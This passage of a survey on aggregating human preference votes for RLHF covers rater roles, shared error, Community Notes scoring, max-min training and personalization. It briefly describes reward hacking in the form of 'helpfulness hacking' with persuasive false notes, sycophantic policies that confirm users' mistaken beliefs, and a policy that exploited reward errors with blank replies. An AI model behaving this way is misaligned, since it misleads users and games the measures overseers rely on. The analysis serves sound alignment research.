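Each of these comparisons assumes that raters' answers can be right or wrong, but whether that holds depends on why the developer consults them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may give *evidence* about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may hold *authority*, in which case their choice counts because they represent the population, as a legislature does.

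| Role | What a vote should match | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would choose | The designers' own labels |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | Agreement between raters |
| Evidence about a community | The spread of views in the community | A representative sample |
| Authority | No outside standard | Fair selection of raters |

With extension, the common standard is the designers' own. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its developers, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. Agreeing with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time counted against applicants for rating work. A shared component fitted to such raters is right to the extent that it matches the designers' judgments, and the designers can overrule it when it doesn't.

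The case for removing rater-specific deviations is strongest for questions of fact. If two raters disagree about whether a dose is safe, at least one is wrong. But when a developer wants to know a community's views, disagreement among raters is part of that information, and a single score hides it.

When raters hold authority, no correct answer exists before they vote. The shared component is then the outcome of a voting rule, which can be judged for fairness but not accuracy. Coyne gives the example of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but whether the chatbot should decline raises questions of democratic legitimacy, so Coyne recommends the authority model. He thinks designers can usually settle questions of tone by their own preferences.

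An ordinary preference vote mixes these cases. Coyne notes that helpfulness alone includes correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and he recommends a separate process for each quality. Without clear instructions, some raters will guess at company policy, while others report their own view or try to speak for the public. He calls this *fragmentation* and suggests it may partly explain why raters often disagree. A shared component fitted to such votes combines answers to different questions, so even a perfect fit wouldn't recover a single standard.

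### When averaging helps

For factual questions, averaging can produce a judgment better than any individual rater's. If 101 raters are each right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98$$

This is Condorcet's jury theorem at work. Each rater makes many mistakes, but a majority of them rarely make the same mistake at once.

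Now suppose that everyone is misled on a fifth of the items, perhaps because fluent writing hides an error. The majority is wrong on all of those items and right on 98 percent of the others, so it is right on about 78 percent of all items. Adding raters can raise that figure to at most 80 percent.

Developers cannot detect this problem by measuring agreement between raters. Two raters agree on only 52 percent of the ordinary items, because both are right on 36 percent and both are wrong on 16 percent, but they always agree on the misleading items. A developer who kept only the labels with high agreement would therefore keep every misleading item, although Coyne considers agreement a suitable check for factual questions.

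Preference datasets usually have far fewer than 101 raters per pair, which leaves plenty of independent error to remove. A majority of five raters who are each right 60 percent of the time is right only 68 percent of the time. A model that pools information across pairs and gives less weight to unreliable raters could do better. But it can't detect errors that all raters share, just as votes can't reveal raters' average bias toward a feature such as length.

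### Working conditions that shift many raters

Working conditions are one possible source of shared error. Companies often hire raters through a small number of vendors, so many raters may see the same distressing material and face the same workload. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that sustained stress may change which responses raters prefer. They suggest that raters under strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over ones that move on to advice.

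Their model of the effect is simple. Let $p_0$ be the share of votes that a response would receive without any strain, $f$ the share of votes that raters cast under strain, and $\delta$ the change that strain makes to the preference. The share that the reward model learns from is

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of votes come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a comforting response, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward gap of about 0.12. With a drift penalty of 0.1, even this small gap would multiply the best policy's odds of giving the comforting response by about 3.3.

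Averaging does not remove this shift, even if raters vote independently, because the shift moves the average itself. Separately, correlation between raters gives the developer less information than the number of raters implies. For groups of $n$ raters whose answers have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by $1+(n-1)\rho$. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

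Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk didn't test any of this on raters. The values in their calculations are illustrative, and most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not from preference ranking. One of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content, but testing it would require companies' internal records.

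They also plan a pilot study on three training stages of Tulu 3, a publicly available language model. It would test whether the model's replies to distressed users show the predicted style. The 200 prompts would also include neutral questions and borderline safety cases. A positive result wouldn't show that strained raters caused the style, since the developers may have wanted a warm style or used other training data that produced it.

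The argument does expose a weakness in the usual way of evaluating reward models. If the held-out votes come from raters under the same strain, a reward model that has learned the bias will predict them well. Knowing which rater cast each vote wouldn't fully solve this, because a rater's state can change during a session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend looking for drift in data with timestamps and rater records, and comparing raters' judgments under neutral and stressful conditions.

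### How Community Notes finds common ground

Community Notes is a large public system that acts on a shared component. Contributors on X write notes to add context to posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate those notes. X displays a note under the post if its score is high enough. The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the scoring model, though X has changed some of the details since. For rater $u$ and note $n$, it predicts a rating between 0 (not helpful) and 1 (helpful):

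$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The overall mean $\mu$ measures how readily raters call notes helpful. The rater intercept $i_u$ adjusts for one rater's leniency, like the offset in Raj's method. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a spectrum of viewpoints, which the algorithm learns from the ratings without data on anyone's politics. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

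The note intercept $i_n$ is the note's appeal after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint. It is shared because it adds the same amount to every rater's prediction, while $f_u f_n$ varies by rater. A recommender system would use the full sum to predict what each person will like. Community Notes instead uses $i_n$ alone to decide what everyone sees.

Suppose two notes each have 100 raters, 80 from a camp with $f_u = 1$ and 20 from a camp with $f_u = -1$. Let $\mu + i_u$ be 0.3 for every rater, and ignore shrinkage.

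| Note | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Helpful overall | $i_n$ | $f_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Second | 90% | 15% | 75% | 0.225 | 0.375 |

A simple count can't distinguish the notes. In the published version of the algorithm, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear, so Twitter would have shown only the first note.

As in the earlier models, the ratings alone don't determine the shared component. The developer can add a constant $c$ to every rater's position $f_u$ and subtract $c f_n$ from every note's intercept without changing any prediction. For example, moving the zero point of the spectrum from midway between the camps to the average rater's position raises the second note's intercept to 0.45, the same as the first note's. The ratings therefore can't determine whether the shared component should give equal weight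 to each camp or to each rater.

The algorithm minimises squared prediction error plus shrinkage penalties on the squared intercepts (weighted 0.15) and squared factors (weighted 0.03). The heavier penalty on intercepts makes the model explain ratings by viewpoint where possible. According to Wojcik and colleagues, a note can then get a high intercept only if raters with a range of viewpoints find it helpful.

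The published algorithm also fitted the model twice. After the first fit, it removed raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66 percent of the time and those who had written too many poorly rated notes. These rules removed about half the raters. They may have kept careless people from influencing the scores, but they could also remove thoughtful dissenters, as filtering out inconsistent raters could.

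### Whether the published notes are accurate

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared this model with an earlier rule that pooled the ratings and selected notes that at least 84 percent of raters found helpful. In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 Twitter users, people who saw the model's notes were 41 percent less likely to agree with a post's claim than people who saw no note. People who saw the earlier rule's notes were 22 percent less likely to agree. Republicans rated the model's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the earlier rule's notes, and Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful.

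A larger survey of 15,935 users in April 2022 found a 26 percent reduction, with no significant difference between the parties. The notes in this survey had to meet a lower bar than Twitter used for displaying them, which may explain the smaller effect.

The December survey is direct evidence that a shared component can do better than a pooled vote. But it measured whether notes changed people's minds, not whether the notes were true. Contributors had chosen posts they thought were misleading, and the researchers counted less agreement with those posts as better understanding, so a persuasive but false note on an accurate post would also have counted as a success.

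Independent checks of accuracy are more limited. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which contributors' verdicts often matched those of professional fact-checkers. *Fact-check?* (2026) measured accuracy against the chatbot Grok's verdicts on 19,042 posts that people had asked about. Its figures make it possible to separate the note writers' contribution from that of the raters and the algorithm.

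| Grok's verdict on the post | Someone wrote a note flagging it | X displayed one, where someone had written it | X displayed a note, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 25.4% | 27.5% | 7.0% |
| Accurate | 10.0% | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Writers were about 2.5 times as likely to flag a post if Grok judged it inaccurate. Once a flagging note existed, X was about 1.8 times as likely to display it if Grok had judged the post inaccurate. The rating stage favoured accurate corrections, but more of the overall difference came from which posts writers chose to flag. There may also be fewer errors than the table implies, because 37.4 percent of the displayed notes on posts that Grok judged true dealt with framing, context or secondary details and didn't dispute the main claim. Some of Grok's verdicts may also be wrong.

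### What the system leaves unpublished

Most notes never receive a verdict. Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 8.3 percent of about 1.6 million notes from the first four years reached Helpful status, while 87.7 percent stayed in the category "Needs More Ratings". Among posts with at least one proposed note, 13.55 percent ever had one that reached Helpful status. Rates for health notes were similar. *Better with Experience* (2026) found that 13.1 percent of 48,295 health notes received a verdict and 10.1 percent were Helpful.

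Notes that reach Helpful status often arrive late. Mohammadi and colleagues found an average delay of 26 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) measured a mean of 21.7 hours from writing to Helpful status but a median of 6.2 hours, so a minority of very slow notes raises the average. For misleading health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before it received a verdict.

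The system withholds some notes by design, because Wojcik and colleagues preferred missing good notes to displaying bad ones. But the missing notes aren't a random sample. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) in which accurate notes were less likely to reach Helpful status when the topic was more polarising. They also cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which reported that 74 percent of accurate notes about the 2024 US election never appeared. Poynter (2024) reported that in the three days before that election, fewer than 6 percent of roughly 15,000 notes on all topics reached Helpful status.

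This can happen because the scoring model attributes much of a note's support to viewpoint when one side welcomes the note and the other rejects it. Even an accurate note then gets a low intercept. Agreement across camps is therefore some evidence that a note is accurate, but disagreement is poor evidence that it is inaccurate.

Raters don't always act independently either. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note reached Helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and after about a day the note lost that status. Simulations suggest the campaign could have caused the change, though the timing doesn't prove that it did. Mohammadi and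 colleagues cite work by Truong and colleagues, who ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets and found that a small fraction of biased or low-quality raters could keep helpful notes from being published.

### Using the score as a training reward

If the note intercept identifies good notes, a developer could train a language model to write notes with high intercepts. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes this and calls it *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. A reward model would predict how different types of contributor would rate a new note. The system would then calculate the note's intercept from these predicted ratings and use it as the reward. People would still rate every finished note before publication.

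The proposal would use rater-conditioned predictions to produce one reward for everyone. Li, De and colleagues describe how it could work but don't test it. Part of the idea has been tested in a related system called Supernotes. Mohammadi and colleagues describe how a language model writes several candidate notes, and a second model selects the one that a simulated jury of varied raters would find most helpful. Contributors rated the selected notes as significantly more helpful than the best human-written ones. That result supports the predictions of helpfulness, but doesn't show that the notes were more accurate.

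Li, De and colleagues warn that training could widen the gap between helpfulness and accuracy, a problem they call "helpfulness hacking". Human note writers may tend to win support from both camps by being accurate and citing good sources. A model trained to maximise the score could find other ways, such as a neutral tone and impressive references for a false claim. It might also settle on bland notes that offend nobody. Li, De and colleagues suggest rewarding new approaches as well as high scores, and giving raters AI tools that argue for and against a note.

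Training would also remove the option to withhold judgment, an important safeguard that Community Notes uses for most notes. A reward model has to score every response, including those on which raters have reached no consensus. The accuracy of the small share of notes that X displays is therefore little evidence of how well the same score would rank ordinary responses.

### Crowds and experts on the same items

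The best evidence on how a crowd's combined judgment compares with experts' comes from research on fact-checking. Wojcik and colleagues review several studies, whose results are mixed. In one study, accuracy ratings from small, politically balanced groups of crowd workers predicted whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true. In another, a large enough panel of informed workers outperformed three expert journalists. In a third, even well-informed workers with help from algorithms did worse than professional fact-checkers. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) also cites several studies in which crowds were about as accurate as experts.

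These studies show that a crowd can sometimes approach expert accuracy, but they don't show that removing rater-specific deviations brings it closer. Another study in Wojcik and colleagues' review suggests that any method of combining votes has limits. Professional fact-checkers evaluated online information better than students and historians with doctorates, apparently because they were more likely to leave the page and check other sources. If raters see only two responses and don't look anything up, they may all lack the same information. Giving them time and sources could correct errors that would remain even with a better statistical model.

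MultiPref allows a more direct test because it includes both experts and crowd workers. A researcher could fit a pooled reward and a rater-conditioned reward to only the crowd workers' votes, then compare how well the pooled reward and the shared component of the rater-conditioned reward predict the experts' choices. If the shared component did better, that would be evidence that removing crowd workers' individual deviations brings the reward closer to expert judgment. The MultiPref results from Ferrara and colleagues and from Fang and colleagues don't answer this question.

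Experts' errors would limit what such a test could show. Suppose each expert independently gives the careful answer 80 percent of the time. Two experts would then agree on 68 percent of pairs, and even a perfect reward would match a single expert's choice only 80 percent of the time. Using only the pairs where both experts agree would give a cleaner test, because their answer would be right about 94 percent of the time, but it would leave out many of the hardest cases. The calculation also fails if experts make the same mistakes. The researcher could check factual claims against reliable sources, but on questions of tone, a match would show only that experts and crowd workers have similar tastes.

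## Whose reward should a policy be trained on?

To train a policy, a developer needs one number for each response. A rater-conditioned reward model gives a separate number for each rater, so the developer must decide whose to use. The options are each user's own reward, the shared component alone, the reward of one trusted rater, or a rule that combines all the raters' rewards. When raters disagree, these options can lead to different policies.

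### Three responses and three types of rater

Suppose raters fall into three types, and a prompt has three possible responses with these rewards:

| Response | Type 1 (60%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (10%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.76 | −0.5 |

If the policy maximizes each user's own reward, type 1 gets A, type 2 gets C and type 3 gets B. The average reward is 0.90 and nobody gets less than 0.3. No single response given to everyone has a higher average or a higher minimum, but the developer has to know each user's type. If a system identifies a share $q$ of users correctly and guesses the rest in proportion to the types' sizes, the average is about $0.90q + 0.62(1-q)$, which exceeds the 0.76 from giving everyone C only if $q$ is above one half. Eldagla and colleagues could recover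 so little individual taste from real votes that one half may be hard to reach.

A developer may also want one policy for everyone. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider a single policy essential when a chatbot can't observe its users' types, and possibly preferable when a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. The developer then needs a rule for choosing, and reasonable rules give different answers. A is the largest type's first choice, and if everyone votes by their ranking, it beats B by 60 to 40 and C by 70 to 30. C has the highest average, and B has the best worst case.

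Training on the shared component still requires the same choice, because the component can be defined in more than one way. If it is the average of the raters' rewards, the policy produces C. If it is chosen so that as many raters as possible have no deviation from it, it equals type 1's reward and the policy produces A. The usual pooled reward also depends on how consistently raters vote. With the rewards in the table and Bradley–Terry choices, C has the highest Borda count and ranks first. If every reward were 30 times as large, raters would almost always vote according to their own rankings, and A would rank first even though those rankings were unchanged.

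Trusting one rater means giving everyone the response that this rater's type prefers. That can be reasonable when the rater is trusted for their knowledge, such as a pharmacist's knowledge of doses. When a question is settled by raters' authority instead, Coyne finds it implausible that a single annotator has any. A random or representative group could have some authority, though probably only if the developer also consented.

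### Training for the worst-served type

Chakraborty and colleagues developed a method for the worst-case rule. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take it from the egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

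where $r_u$ is the reward of type $u$ and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The method first finds the types with a version of expectation-maximization that assigns each rater to exactly one type. It then trains the policy in a loop. Each step estimates the average reward the current policy earns from each type, then updates the policy to increase the reward from the type where it is lowest. In the example, a policy that mostly produces C earns least from type 3, so the next update favours B. If the policy shifts toward A, it earns least from types 2 and 3, and training moves it away from A. Without the drift penalty, the best policy always produces B.

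Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. If $\phi^*$ stands for the weights of the pooled reward and $\phi^*_u$ for those of type $u$, then

$$\|\phi^*-\phi^*_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where $\eta_u$ is the type's share of the population, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the response features. For two equally distinctive types, one with 10 percent of raters and the other with 60 percent, the guaranteed mismatch is 2.25 times as large for the smaller type. A similar bound applies to how much worse the trained policy serves each type than a policy of its own would.

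Their small experiment used GPT-2 to write movie reviews. Four fifths of the simulated raters preferred positive reviews and one fifth preferred short ones. Training on a pooled reward produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case, because each group was indifferent to what the other cared about and a single review can satisfy both. No response satisfies both groups in the example with A, B and C.

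The larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. A pooled reward trained on equal numbers from two groups predicted about 70 percent of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42 percent, worse than chance. Expectation-maximization sorted every rater into the right group by the fourth round. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained policy's answers to the original model's on three datasets, each with two groups. The second group was the minority in the 10 to 1 mix.

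| Dataset and group | Max-min | Pooled, even mix | Pooled, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, first group | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| P1, second group | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2, first group | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| P2, second group | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3, first group | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| P3, second group | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Max-min training beat the unbalanced pooled policy for the second group by 10 to 15 points on every dataset. But its two rewards appear to come from an even mix of raters, so the even-mix column is the fairer comparison, and there its lead was 1 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, and with one comparison per prompt the standard error of a win rate is about 7 points. The results suggest that max-min training protects a minority from being outvoted, but they are weak evidence that it beats a pooled reward fitted to balanced data.

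### The zero point of each reward

Adding a constant to one type's rewards doesn't change the probability of any vote, but it can change which response the max-min rule picks, because the rule compares levels of reward between types. If type 3's rewards all rise by 1, they become 1, 1.3 and 0.5 for A, B and C. The lowest rewards for the three responses are then 0, 0.3 and 0.5, so the rule picks C.

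Measuring each type's gain over the starting model seems natural, but it is another choice of zero and it changes the rule's pick. If the starting model produces the three responses equally often, its average reward is about 0.73 from type 1, 0.40 from type 2 and −0.07 from type 3. Relative to those levels, the worst result is −0.40 for A and −0.43 for both B and C, so the rule now narrowly picks A. Each of the three responses has the best worst case under some choice of zero.

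Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this objection. Different sets of rewards can be consistent with the same votes. Under weak conditions, the only way to combine the types' rewards that ranks responses the same for all those sets is a weighted sum plus a constant, which rules out max-min. The weighted sum keeps the same ranking because adding a constant to one type's rewards raises every response's total equally. Among such sums, they favour the average over raters, since any other weights would count some people more than others.

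The objection applies when comparisons are the only data. Fang and colleagues used labels that mark a single response as acceptable or not, and such labels, collected from each type of rater, could set a common zero point for their rewards. Max-min would then mean choosing the response that is most acceptable to whichever type finds it least acceptable. Averaging rewards across types also has a weakness, because it treats consistent votes as strong preferences.

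Max-min training also ignores the size of a type and the reason for its dissatisfaction. Suppose type 3 dislikes C because C corrects a popular mistake about a medicine. Max-min training would still withhold C from the other 90 percent. If expectation-maximization creates a type from careless or hostile raters, training for the worst-served type can let those raters control the policy. Averaging limits their influence to their share of the population.

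A developer who wants to train a policy on the average reward needs to know something about who voted. Shirali and colleagues found that two votes from the same rater are enough for an approximate correction to DPO. They also derived a loss that finds the best policy for the average exactly, given enough data and votes from every type of rater on every comparison. However, this loss uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and they prove that no loss that trains the policy directly in this way can use the others and still find the best policy. If ten types voted independently and each was equally likely to favor either response, only one comparison in 512 would be unanimous on average. They also propose training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which requires more compute and storage.

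### How far pooled training can fall short

If the average is the goal, researchers can measure how much of it a method loses. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's *distortion* as

$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

They take the term from social choice theory, the study of rules for collective decisions. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a rater prefers the first of two responses with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_1-u_2))$. Raters choose more consistently when $\beta$ is larger. With $\beta=5$, a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99 percent of the time.

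Suppose 10 percent of raters value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.045. With $\beta=5$, the majority picks B only 56 percent of the time, but B still gets 50.1 percent of all votes. A method that follows the vote produces B, whose average utility is 0.04, compared with 0.10 for A. If the two responses swapped roles, the votes would be almost the same, so with one vote per person nobody could tell the two populations apart.

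This loss of a factor of about 2.5 is close to a general limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one vote per person, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 2.53 when $\beta=5$. For standard RLHF with no limit on drift, the distortion is at least about $\beta$ and at most proportional to $\beta^2$. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the general limit. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in a vote, and its distortion is about $\beta/2$.

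The gap widens when the policy has to stay near a reference model, as it does in practice. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it is unbounded if the two responses in a comparison aren't sampled independently. The same is true of DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. These worst-case results don't predict the loss on ordinary data. On the simulated personas that Aouad and colleagues used to test the Sign Estimator, pooling still favoured the right response on most pairs.

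Collecting more votes from each person doesn't help by itself. The lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning, because neither uses information about which votes came from the same rater. A method that used this information and had enough votes from each rater could recover that rater's utilities up to a constant, then choose the response with the highest average utility. This is the best theoretical argument for conditioning on the rater even when everyone will get the same policy. The argument assumes that the raters share one scale and one $\beta$.

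Pooling can also favour a response that nobody strongly prefers. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of people who read summaries. The first gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries win just over half the votes against either, so the pooled reward ranks them first. Conitzer and colleagues (2024), whom Gölz and colleagues cite, are among those who have warned that ignoring disagreement can produce unfair outcomes.

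### A simulated election

Another approach is to predict how each person would rank the options and then hold a vote using those predictions. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does this for small groups discussing political questions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in Britain, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

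Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion. A 70-billion-parameter language model then drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground. A smaller reward model takes a person's opinion together with each draft and predicts how that person would rank all 16. The researchers fitted this reward model to participants' real rankings under the Bradley–Terry model. It is conditioned on the rater only through their written opinion. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the draft that beats every other head to head, if there is one. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the rule roughly discards the narrowest majorities until a winner emerges. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with their critiques.

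Tessler and colleagues chose a rule under which near-identical candidates can't split the vote. This matters when a language model writes the candidates, because several drafts may differ by only a few words. Because the rule uses only rankings, it doesn't need people's rewards to share a zero or unit, but it also ignores how strongly people prefer one candidate to another. In the example with three types, it would choose A, although choosing C would lower the majority's reward by only 0.1 and raise type 2's by 0.9.

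In 75 groups, participants compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, who was a fellow participant with some training and a bonus for winning. They preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediator's 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view. People also preferred the revised statements to the first versions in about two thirds of cases.

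Groups also moved closer together. The gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that reached unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups that only read each other's opinions showed no such change. The researchers estimated from text embeddings that the first statements gave the minority a weight of 0.29, which matched its average share of 29 percent, and that the revised statements gave it 0.36. People's own views still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

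*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, attributes most of the system's success to the simulated election, based on tests that removed parts of the system. Those tests support predicting and combining individual rankings, but they don't show that the Schulze method works better than averaging would have. The essay favors rankings because adding up strengths of preference requires comparing one person's feelings with another's and may reward people who exaggerate. A weakness of rankings is that the reward model may misread people who write in non-standard English and so cast the wrong votes for them. The essay suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

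The system does no fact-checking. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement, and their test with a representative sample of 200 people left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly would normally hear. According to the essay, maximising endorsement in much larger groups might lead to short, bland statements. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

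### What separate rewards cost

Serving each user's own reward avoids the need for a common rule, but each reward is then trained on less data. If 1,000 raters make 20 choices each, a pooled reward is trained on 20,000 choices, while a reward for a type with 10 percent of the raters is trained on 2,000, so its margin of error is about three times as wide. Aouad and colleagues saw a similar effect when two types recovered the population's average better than five did. Some methods, such as EM-DPO, also train a separate policy for each type, and each copy of a 7-billion-parameter policy takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Methods that give one policy a vector for each rater, such as P-RLHF, need only one copy of the policy.

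Training on one person's reward can also make the chatbot repeat that person's mistakes. This is a form of *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is false. Suppose the shared component puts a true answer 1 ahead of a false one, but the false answer confirms what a user already believes, and the user's deviation favours it by 1.5. The user's own reward then puts the false answer ahead by 0.5. With a drift penalty of 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the best policy for the user's reward favours the false answer by $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. The best policy for the shared component alone favours the true answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1.

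Pooling offers some protection here because people on opposite sides of a question want to hear opposite things, so their votes partly cancel out. Preferences they share, such as enjoying praise, stay in the pooled reward. A policy trained on pooled votes may also learn to agree with opinions that a user states in the prompt, but a rater-conditioned policy can learn which beliefs to confirm even when the user hasn't mentioned them.

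A policy can also exploit errors that come from estimating the reward rather than from the user's own judgments. For example, P-RLHF produced blank replies for simulated raters who liked short summaries. Such errors are more likely when the reward is estimated from only a few choices. Shrinkage helps at first, but it weakens as a user votes more, so it gives little protection against flattery that the user consistently rewards.

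The usual tests of personalization can't detect sycophancy. The tests of P-RLHF, LoRe, PReF and variational preference learning measured how well a model predicted or satisfied real or simulated raters, so a false answer that the rater liked would have counted as a success. A test of sycophancy would need questions with known answers and users who hold different mistaken beliefs. Researchers could train one policy on each user's own reward and another on the shared component, and compare how often each agrees with the users' mistaken beliefs.

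### Personalization within limits

Defenders of personalization can reply that a policy doesn't have to follow a user's reward in everything. A developer could let length, tone and level of detail vary between users while holding everyone's answers to the same standards of accuracy and safety. This fits Coyne's recommendation to split annotation into qualities and decide the raters' role in each. The approach works best for qualities that a developer can measure separately. Tone is harder to separate from accuracy when the user prefers confident answers to uncertain questions.

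A cruder method is to cap each deviation. If every response's deviation must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, deviations can change the gap between two responses by at most 1, so a true answer that leads by 2 in the shared component stays ahead for every user. In the sycophancy example, the true answer leads by only 1, so the worst case under this cap is a tie, and a tighter cap would keep the true answer ahead.

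Tighter caps also remove differences that a user has good reason to want. In the example with three types, suppose the shared component is the average reward, so that A, B and C score 0.60, 0.30 and 0.76. Type 3's deviations are −0.60, 0 and −1.26. With a cap of 0.5, type 3's rewards become 0.10, 0.30 and 0.26, and the policy still gives type 3 users B. With a cap of 0.2, the rewards become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.56, and the policy gives them C, the response they like least. The cap has the same effect whether they dislike C because of a mistaken belief or because C would harm them, and it may not be possible to tell which from the votes.
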